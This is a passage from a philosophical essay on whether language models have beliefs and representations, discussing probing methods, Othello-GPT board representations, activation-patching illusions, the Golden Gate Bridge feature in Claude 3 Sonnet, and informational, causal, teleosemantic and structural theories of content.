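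Lederman and Mahowald also have an argument based on new names rather than prediction. They show that treating a model like a library or a photocopier, which passes on meaningful text without believing anything, can explain even sentences that nobody has written before, but has trouble explaining new names. When they asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure under an invented name, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data, where nobody uses it for him. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone because a speaker intends it to, so the reference could be explained if the model has intentions.

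The user's intentions might instead explain why the name refers to Robespierre, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would still refer to him if a random process had generated the prompt. Someone who doubts that models have intentions is likely to doubt this too, and can say that the name only seems to refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that reply, and claim only that the example provides some evidence for attributing beliefs and intentions to models.

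The stronger evidence comes from prediction, and it has improved since Lederman and Mahowald wrote. Smolin and Wilder's results for the most capable models do well on all three of Lederman and Mahowald's criteria. The predictions are accurate, they carry over to new framings and subjects, and they need only one number per case and a simple rule. For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that these models have degrees of belief about the cases. The evidence is weaker for conversations in which someone puts the model under pressure, and for less capable models. Dennett would add that attributing a belief has to predict behaviour better than any simpler description does. Lederman and Mahowald expect interpretability research to leave the case for beliefs unaffected, because its explanations will be too complicated to use for prediction. They may be too confident, since some explanations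 of how a model works are simple. For example, if a model recalls a rule about Moore's paradox, that explanation may predict its answers better than attributing an understanding of assertion to it.

For a realist, these results leave open whether the models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder calculated $z$ from the model's answers, and their method doesn't show that any state inside the network corresponds to it. Block's conversation machine would also pass their test if its programmers had written coherent replies. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. But their method assigns a number to each patient, so researchers can check whether anything in the model's activations rises and falls with that number. If they find such a state and increase it, the model should state a higher probability, become more likely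 to choose screening and be more willing to bet.

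## Finding an inner state that carries and uses the information

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that tracks the model's estimates about kidney patients. The direction might help produce the model's answers, or it might be a by-product that has no effect on them. Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property in a particular case.

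Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model from Google, has learned to classify sentences by whether they are grammatical, but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. Testing this explanation requires knowing what would count as BERT representing a word as a verb. Harding draws her conditions for representation from existing theories and offers them as building blocks, not a complete definition.

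### Turning the conditions into experiments

Choose a layer. The layers up to that point turn an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the layers after it turn $h(s)$ into an output. Let $Z$ be the property in question, such as a word's part of speech. The information that the activations carry about it is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the average uncertainty left once the activations are known. Nobody can calculate the last term directly for vectors with thousands of entries. But a probe's expected loss, which penalises it for giving the right answer a low probability, can't be smaller than that term. If nouns and verbs are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences indicates that the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits. To test for information,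 then, a researcher trains a probe and tries it on new inputs.

To test for use, she removes the information and sees whether the output gets worse. Harding places two requirements on the edit $a$. For every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the property, and every plausible probe $g_Y$ for any other property,

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

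The edit must make probes' predictions of $Z$ less certain while leaving the readings for everything else about the same. The change in those readings can be measured with $D_{KL}$, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit removes the information about singular and plural, the two should become about equally likely. If "was" gets 99% instead, the edit has disturbed something else.

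To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with an input the model got wrong. They push the activations towards the true value of the property, again leaving other properties alone, and check whether the output improves. If BERT classified the sentence as ungrammatical because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, pushing the activations towards "noun" should raise the probability of "grammatical".

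No experiment can check every probe and every property, so Harding treats these tests as ideals that real experiments approach to different degrees. One popular method trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, trains another, and continues until linear probes fail. Harding points out that this can also damage information about other properties whose directions overlap with the removed ones. Removing only a single direction may leave the same information elsewhere, where a new probe can find it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) rejects single-direction removal as a test of whether the network needs the information.

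Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps similar conditions on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map, and a perfect map held the wrong way round reliably leads her astray, so accuracy alone doesn't explain success. This is a fair point about representation in general, but an inner state must be capable of being false to be a belief. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, since having a map should explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other. Yetman requires the information to support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that still succeeds when circumstances change a little.

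### A board inferred from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. One move can change the colour of many discs, but a list of moves records only where the players placed new ones.

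In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training, the model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the network does not use a look-up table, which would have no entries for the missing games.

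The 1.7% error rate reported earlier for reading the board came from probes with a hidden layer. The same kind of probe got about 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so training had made the board far easier for these probes to read. Linear probes got at least 20.4% wrong on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% or more they got wrong on the untrained one.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations. To change E6 from white to black, say, they moved the activation vector $x$ in small steps that made the probe more likely to read the altered board $B'$:

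$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. When they edited one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original disc, using information the edit hadn't changed. Editing five successive layers worked best.

For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, the error count was the number of legal moves missing from the network's $N$ most probable moves, plus the number of illegal moves among them. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

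This is good evidence of use by Harding's standard, because the predictions changed as the altered square required. The low error count also suggests that the edits left most of the board intact, since disturbing other squares would have caused more errors. The evidence of misrepresentation is weaker, because the edits show that the network can be put into a state that is false of the game so far, while her test concerns mistakes the network makes by itself. A researcher could check whether the probe shows a square in the wrong state when the network proposes an illegal move, and then correct that square. A version trained on championship games would supply plenty of cases, because 5.17% of its top choices were illegal.

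### Mine and yours

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the Othello result with an analogy. Someone playing Othello hears a bird outside calling out moves, nearly all of them legal, and later finds that it has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the board. Suppose the bird used sunflower seeds for the pieces of whichever player was about to move, and swapped all the seeds after every turn. An observer who assumed sunflower seeds stood for black would think the layout was wrong half the time, even though it recorded the game perfectly.

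Othello-GPT has a code like this. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes on the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view. With these labels, linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly.

| Probe | Squares right, earliest point probed | Squares right, best layer |
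|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of mine and $-1$ for one of yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then $c = mt$. A linear probe that has only $m$ and $t$ to work with computes $am + bt + k$, and this must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

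$$a+b+k>0, \qquad -a-b+k>0, \qquad a-b+k<0, \qquad -a+b+k<0$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives $k > 0$, and adding the other pair gives $k < 0$, so no linear probe can satisfy all four. A probe with a hidden layer can easily learn the product.

The new labels also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated small steps with a single addition at each layer. Adding the "mine" direction for a square turned an opponent's disc into the player's own and cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

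### Whether one description is correct

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white" and back. The flipping experiments are consistent with both descriptions, because turning a black disc white on black's turn is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours". Since both descriptions predict the same moves, choosing between them looks like a choice of notation by Dennett's standard, and "mine or yours" is more convenient.

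A realist can cite further evidence that the direction stands for "mine" rather than for black. The "mine" direction works on both players' turns, whereas the effect of a direction for black would have to switch each turn, because a black disc helps the current player on one turn and obstructs them on the next. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention operations that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network builds its board from "mine" and "yours". This encoding also suits the task, because whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs, not on their colour.

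These findings favour "mine or yours" as a description of what the later layers use. A researcher could test this more directly by reversing only the network's record of whose turn it is. If the later layers combine a stored colour with that record, the network should switch to predicting the other player's legal moves, but if they use "mine" and "yours" directly, its predictions should stay the same.

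Even a clear result would not show that the network has a single correct description. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. One can call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have one true decomposition, and think different ones suit different purposes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that probing each square separately misses some of Othello's structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts. That matters to a realist like Fodor, who expects representations to have parts that recur in different thoughts.

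Still, some descriptions can be wrong about the mechanism. If reversing the record of whose turn it is had no effect, it would be wrong to say that the later layers work out legal moves from stored colours, though the network could still have the information that E6 is black. Whether its states are about discs on a board or only about patterns in lists of moves depends on what gives a state its content.

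### Probes that do the work themselves

Goldstein and Levinstein raise a more basic worry about probes. Othello-GPT's activations might preserve only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its own training and compute the board from those moves, even if the network never did.

Measuring how much information a network's activations contain doesn't show what the network has computed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a network's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. It concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. That is sensible for measuring information, but activations could pass such a test merely by preserving the input. Researchers also need to know how much of the computation the probe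 is doing.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language network, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

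A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a large hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so we can infer much less about ELMo from the larger probe's success. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

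Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, because activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random tag easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. High selectivity shows only that a property is easier to read than arbitrary labels are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that it indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong if "encodes" implies that the network uses it.

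The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

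For Othello, the untrained network provides a partial check. If the probe could learn the rules and replay the game itself, it should have done well on that network too, to the extent that the network preserves the moves, but it got a quarter of the squares wrong. The success of linear probes is stronger evidence. The full board is not a linear function of the list of moves, so most of the tracking of captures must have happened inside the network.

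### Edits that open a dormant route

An intervention tests the network and not just the probe, but it can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another. They might save an activation while a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation seems to carry the landmark's location. A narrower version copies only the part of the activation along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1:

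$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Suppose that a layer's activation has two entries. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 for both, though a positive value would push the answer towards "Paris". So $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$. If the researcher patches along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, she gets

$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

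The second entry is now 1, and the model leans towards "Paris". This layer normally contributes nothing to the choice between the cities, even though she seems to have found where the model represents the location. If she had copied the whole vector, the answer would not have changed, because the later layers ignore the only entry that differs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a real model whose task was to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. They searched for directions that strongly affected the answer and found one in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They also showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a common way of editing facts in a model's weights. Editing a layer could therefore make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome even if that layer never stored the tower's location.

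Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The definition is open to dispute because one can also describe the layer in the example above as having two directions, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which both carry the location and whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this equivalent description but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

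Under either description, the arithmetic shows that a successful patch isn't enough to establish that the model normally uses the patched direction. Researchers can also check whether patching the whole layer has an effect, and whether other experiments find the same route through the network. Makelov and colleagues found one direction that passed further tests of this kind.

The problem is less likely to affect the Othello results. Researchers chose the directions because they matched the board, not because editing them changed the model's moves, and the edits then produced the right set of legal moves. They also edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely.

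### A board built from rules of thumb

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the Othello findings by testing seven language models. It reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without labelled examples. It is less clear how such networks compute the board state and how consistently they use it.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found exceptions. From about the thirtieth move, the network often found the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probe could read the whole board. Late in a game, a shortcut may be enough, since an empty square surrounded by the opponent's discs is probably a legal move. Yet flipping a disc on the internal board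 in these positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network seems to use its internal board alongside simpler methods, so the claim that it uses this board may hold better for some positions than others.

The network may also update its board state through many narrow rules, with no general procedure for tracing lines across the board. The 2025 study of rule-based neurons describes individual neurons by decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the position. One such rule might be that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 holds an opponent's disc with the player's own disc beyond it, the disc on B4 flips. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies how to detect rule violations in the same network, cites a post titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*.

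Narrow rules can still produce a representation of the board. Yetman makes a similar point about a translation program that has never seen "kitty" but groups it with "kitten" because they share pairs of letters. Those groups themselves represent features of the input, though the program may represent letter pairs rather than cats. The evidence for a board in Othello is stronger, since probes can read all 64 squares and edits to the model's representation of them have the right effects.

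But those edits test only how the network uses a board it already represents. Researchers wrote the unreachable boards directly into the activations, so the low error rate doesn't show that the network would compute the right board from an unusual list of moves. If its heuristics failed on such a list, it could represent the wrong board and still predict moves that are legal on that board. That would be misrepresentation in Harding's sense, and correcting the board in the activations should then correct the predicted moves.

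*MetaOthello* (2026) makes harder tests possible by training networks on 40 million sequences from a mixture of Othello-like games. If two games differ in which discs a move flips, the same list of moves leads to different boards, so a network has to keep track of the rules as well as the discs. Researchers can write down the correct board for each game, but nobody has a complete list of the descriptions to compare for a language model's beliefs about the Eiffel Tower. Even in Othello, researchers missed a linear code because of the labels they first chose.

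## Settling what the inner state is about

Othello-GPT's states might be about discs on a board or only about lists of moves. For a language model, there are usually more candidates. A direction in its activations may simultaneously vary with something in the world, what people write about that thing, and a phrase they often use for it.

### One feature, several candidates

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good test case because Anthropic published so much about it in 2024. Anthropic's announcement of the research called the feature "sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", which suggests that it detects text. *Golden Gate Claude*, also from Anthropic, called it "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge", which suggests that it is about the bridge itself.

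The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to more than the bridge's English name. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature was the most active on average in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary of features on text alone. But it responded more weakly to similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and other monuments.

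In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 examples from 0 (unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Examples that strongly activated the feature scored high. However, a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes that by the same scores, the median text that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge, and compares the label to naming water after drowning. One reply to the post argues that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones does less damage to a model's predictions.

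Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is under discussion, or how closely the text relates to the bridge. The dictionary might have separated the features badly, or the label might be slightly wrong. What the feature represents depends on which explanation is right. If activation strength reflects confidence, a weak response to another bridge is a tentative mistake, but if it reflects closeness, the response is correct.

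### Getting out of the dictionary

Someone may doubt that the feature could be about the bridge, since the model has had no direct contact with it. In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad thought that the symbols in a traditional computer program were in the same position, and had meaning only because people interpreted them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a similar problem arises for language models. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than symbols because patterns of word use shape them, but those patterns are still patterns in text.

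They distinguish five things that people call grounding. A representation might refer to something in the world, connect with the senses or with movement, connect with other words, match the usage of other speakers, or link to a body of knowledge. Only reference solves the problem with Harnad's dictionary, where words are defined only by other words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them about this but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has many connections with other features, but so do the entries in Harnad's dictionary with one another, so these connections don't establish that the feature refers to the bridge.

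In a similar thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. Then the person at the other end invents a catapult and starts to discuss it. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't connect the word "catapult" to anything. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They prefer to settle such cases by examining the main theories of what gives a state its content.

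### What the feature carries information about

Fred Dretske's theory of content starts from information. By his definition, a state carries the information that something is true if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be true. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable.

The difference matters for the weak activations. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to a passage about the bridge. Suppose also that the feature is strongly active on 90% of those tokens and on one in ten million of the others. By Bayes' rule,

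$$\Pr(\text{passage about the bridge}\mid\text{strongly active}) \approx \frac{0.9\times 10^{-5}}{0.9\times 10^{-5}+10^{-7}} \approx 99\%$$

which comes close to Dretske's standard. Now suppose that it is weakly active on 5% of the tokens about the bridge and on one in 10,000 of the others. A weak activation then makes it about 500 times more likely than before that the passage is about the bridge, but the probability is still only 0.5%. The feature can therefore carry information about the bridge even when it is weakly active, on the looser definition, although most of the texts that weakly activate it have nothing to do with the bridge.

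These probabilities concern whether the *text* is about the bridge. The bridge itself stands in the same place whatever the model reads, so there is no uncertainty about it for the feature to reduce. If a crew painted the bridge green tonight, the feature would respond to every prompt tomorrow exactly as it does today. Taken alone, an informational theory therefore favours the view that the feature represents something about the text rather than the bridge.

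The information a state carries also leaves too many candidates for what the state is about. A strong activation carries the information that the text mentions a bridge, that it mentions something in California, and that a person probably wrote it. If carrying information requires certainty, no state can carry false information. Dretske proposed that a state's content is fixed by the information it carries at the end of a learning period, so the state can be wrong later. For a language model, the learning period would presumably be its training.

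### Causes and mistakes

Fodor thought that a representation gets its content from what causes it, but saw that this makes mistakes hard to explain. He called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse that, in poor light, sets off the state that dogs usually set off. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake.

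The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon looks much like the Golden Gate Bridge. If a photograph of it activates the feature, the feature may represent both bridges, or it may represent only the Golden Gate Bridge and have activated by mistake. According to Fodor, the answer depends on whether one bridge's effect on the feature relies on the other's. For example, a mule painted with stripes can make someone think of zebras only because zebras do, but zebras would still have that effect if painted mules didn't. Likewise, if the Lisbon bridge activates the feature only because the Golden Gate Bridge does, and the reverse is not true, the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge and its response to the Lisbon bridge is a mistake.

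Researchers could look for this asymmetry by training one network on data that omits the Golden Gate Bridge and another on data that omits the Lisbon bridge. The evidence would be indirect, because Fodor's condition is about how the connections depend on each other now, not the order in which the network learned them.

The same reasoning can also count against the claim that the feature represents the bridge. The bridge affects the network only through what people have written about it and the pictures they have taken. Text about the bridge would still activate the feature if a novelist had invented it, so one could argue that the feature's connection with the bridge relies on its connection with text, and that the feature represents text. The best reply is that the Japanese characters, English words and photographs that activate the feature have the bridge in common, but no common shape.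 A sceptic can answer that they also share the property of being *about* the bridge, but this concedes that what the feature detects can't be described without mentioning the bridge. The sceptic can still claim that the feature classifies inputs by their subject without itself referring to that subject.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's internal state can represent something even when a long causal chain connects the two. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing then causes activations in a model. They add that a state can sometimes represent something that didn't cause it. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and a coming storm, so the reading represents the storm even though neither causes the other.

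### Two identical networks

Causal theories explain why a photograph of one identical twin isn't a photograph of the other. The two pictures might match exactly, but different people stood in front of the camera. These theories are a form of externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on facts outside the system.

A distant planet could have its own red suspension bridge and inhabitants who happen to write, word for word, everything that people here have written. A network trained there in the same way could have the same weights as Claude 3 Sonnet and produce the same activations for every prompt. On a causal theory, each network's bridge feature would be about the bridge on its own planet. No probe or intervention could detect this difference, because the networks would be internally identical. This is one reason Chalmers's version of the problem of interpreting Karl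 gives the interpreter facts about a network's surroundings as well as its activations.

Some people conclude that a model's states have only borrowed meaning, because they depend on human language. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that many human thoughts depend on it too. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned some of the language of physics. If her thought is still about quarks, dependence on other people's words doesn't by itself prevent a model's state from being about quarks.

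### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, base content on function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood is how hearts helped animals survive. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to do so, which explains how it can be false.

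The usual example is a toad that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Toads have the inner state that triggers the snap because it helped their ancestors catch flies. Neander takes the state to represent what it has the function of responding to, which is small, dark, moving things. Millikan takes it to represent what has to be there for the rest of the toad to use the state successfully, which is food. When a toad snaps at an inedible pellet rolling past, its state is accurate on Neander's account and mistaken on Millikan's.

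The Golden Gate Bridge feature didn't evolve by natural selection, so the theory applies to it only if training can play the same role as evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can, because training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. Mutations are random, while training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces errors. They don't think this difference matters, since both processes make it meaningful to say that a state is doing its job or failing at it.

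A related puzzle is Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. He has no history, so by the classical theory his states have no functions and no content. As Landau and Keren explain, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire it as he learns from his successes and failures. Language models also have a history of learning, so if Shea is right, that history is enough to give their states content.

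It is harder to say whether training gives the feature a function that concerns the world or only text. Suppose that 70% of the texts that mention the bridge's colour call it red and 30% call it orange, which is its official colour. If the model gives "red" a probability of $p$ and "orange" the rest, its average loss when it predicts these texts is

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p=0.7$, and it would be lowest there even if the bridge were blue. Now suppose developers train the model further by giving it one point for the correct colour and none otherwise, so that its score depends on the bridge's actual colour. Its average score is $1-p$, so the best policy is to say "orange" every time.

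In the final version of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on this second kind of training. They think a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, even indirectly, and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. Developers fine-tune chatbots to be accurate, among other things. If an inner state survives that process because it helps the model give true answers about the bridge, it meets both conditions.

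Applying this to the feature raises two difficulties. First, people rate the answers in much fine-tuning, so if the raters think the bridge is red, the model is rewarded for answering "red". Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, Wojciech Kryszak similarly objects that a human judges success in any case, as when an engineer tunes a simple controller. This objection has less force when the feedback comes from running a program or measuring something. Second, the feature may have formed earlier, while the model was learning to predict text. Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned model, and finding out what fine-tuning did to the feature would require comparing it before and after.

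Training on text prediction might be enough to settle what an inner state is about in some cases. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word, and that anyone who rules this out risks ruling out representation in human thought too. Evolution selected the toad's ancestors for reproducing, and catching flies was likewise a means to that. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept the argument for board games. In Othello the state of the board determines which moves can come next, so training favours states that track the board. The bridge's colour is different, because what writers think about the colour predicts their words better than the colour does. Where writers are nearly always right, training to predict their words can't favour a state that tracks the facts over one that tracks their opinions.

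The feature's response to pictures doesn't settle what the feature is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with image inputs might represent only patterns of pixels if its training didn't reward it for representing anything more. They think the case is stronger for recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because training these models combines what the robot sees with what it does, and so favours states that help its actions succeed.

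### Matching structures

A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Structural theories hold that mental representations work in a similar way. Williams and colleagues point out that these theories could give interpretability researchers methods that don't start from information. They also note that several philosophers, including Williams in a 2026 paper, have applied the theories to language models.

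Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature has neighbours with similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close by, those for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and those for the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland are further still. The features seem to be arranged by topic, from San Francisco to places that tourists visit, rather than by geography. A geographical arrangement would put Solano County much closer to the bridge than Yosemite, and would not put Skye nearby.

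Goldstein and Levinstein describe work in which Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes that recovered the positions of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2. The result closely resembled a map of the world. But people also tend to mention nearby places together, so the arrangement could match which places appear together in text as well as where they are.

A simpler case shows why structure alone can't settle which of the two is right. Suppose the vectors for north, east, south and west are $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$. Rotating them all by 90 degrees, so that the vector for north points east and so on, preserves every distance and every pair of opposites, so the structure fits the rotated assignment as well as the original. Patel and Pavlick found that GPT-3, given a few examples of directions on small grids, could label directions the examples hadn't covered, even on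 rotated grids. GPT-3 had the relations between the directions, but it needed the examples to connect them to a particular grid. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore think that a theory of content has to combine structure with something else.

Landau and Keren make the same point against the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that larger and better models come to arrange their activations in similar ways because they are all approaching the structure of reality. They answer that similar arrangements don't show what any of the models represent. They cite work from 2026 in which much of the similarity disappeared after the researchers corrected for accidental matches, which are more numerous in larger models.

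Shea's account combines these elements. He allows a state to get its content from a correlation or from a matching structure, provided this relation explains how the system succeeds at its task. What later parts of the system do with the state also matters. If the task is to continue a forum discussion of the bridge, the model succeeds because the feature correlates with the topic of the text. If it is to tell a visitor whether she can walk across, the model succeeds because the feature helps it find facts about the right bridge, and any explanation of why its answer was true has to mention the bridge. A modern chatbot does both tasks, so on Shea's account the feature may well have both contents, one for each task.

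The best-known intervention on the feature is weak evidence about which content the later layers rely on. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model claimed to *be* the Golden Gate Bridge. Neither learning that the text mentions the bridge nor thinking about the bridge should make a model claim this. Smaller changes during ordinary questions would be more informative because they would keep the activation closer to its normal range.

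### Who supplies the label

Cappelen and Dever believe language models have thoughts, but they don't think interpretability research can reveal them. They argue that a thought doesn't require a detectable mechanism, and that finding one isn't enough to show what a system is thinking.

They illustrate the second claim with a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers pick out a neuron or circuit and work out which image would activate it most. They describe the image as a dog's snout and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. Cappelen and Dever object to the step from the image to the description, because the image is only an arrangement of pixels and it is the researchers who call it a snout. For snout detection to be part of the network's own procedure, something about the network has to make the image an image of a snout.

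They compare this to finding that your neurons light up in the shape of Argentina whenever you think about Aristotle. That would be astonishing, but it wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina. They also question why the strongest activation should be the one that reveals content, an objection similar to the complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations.

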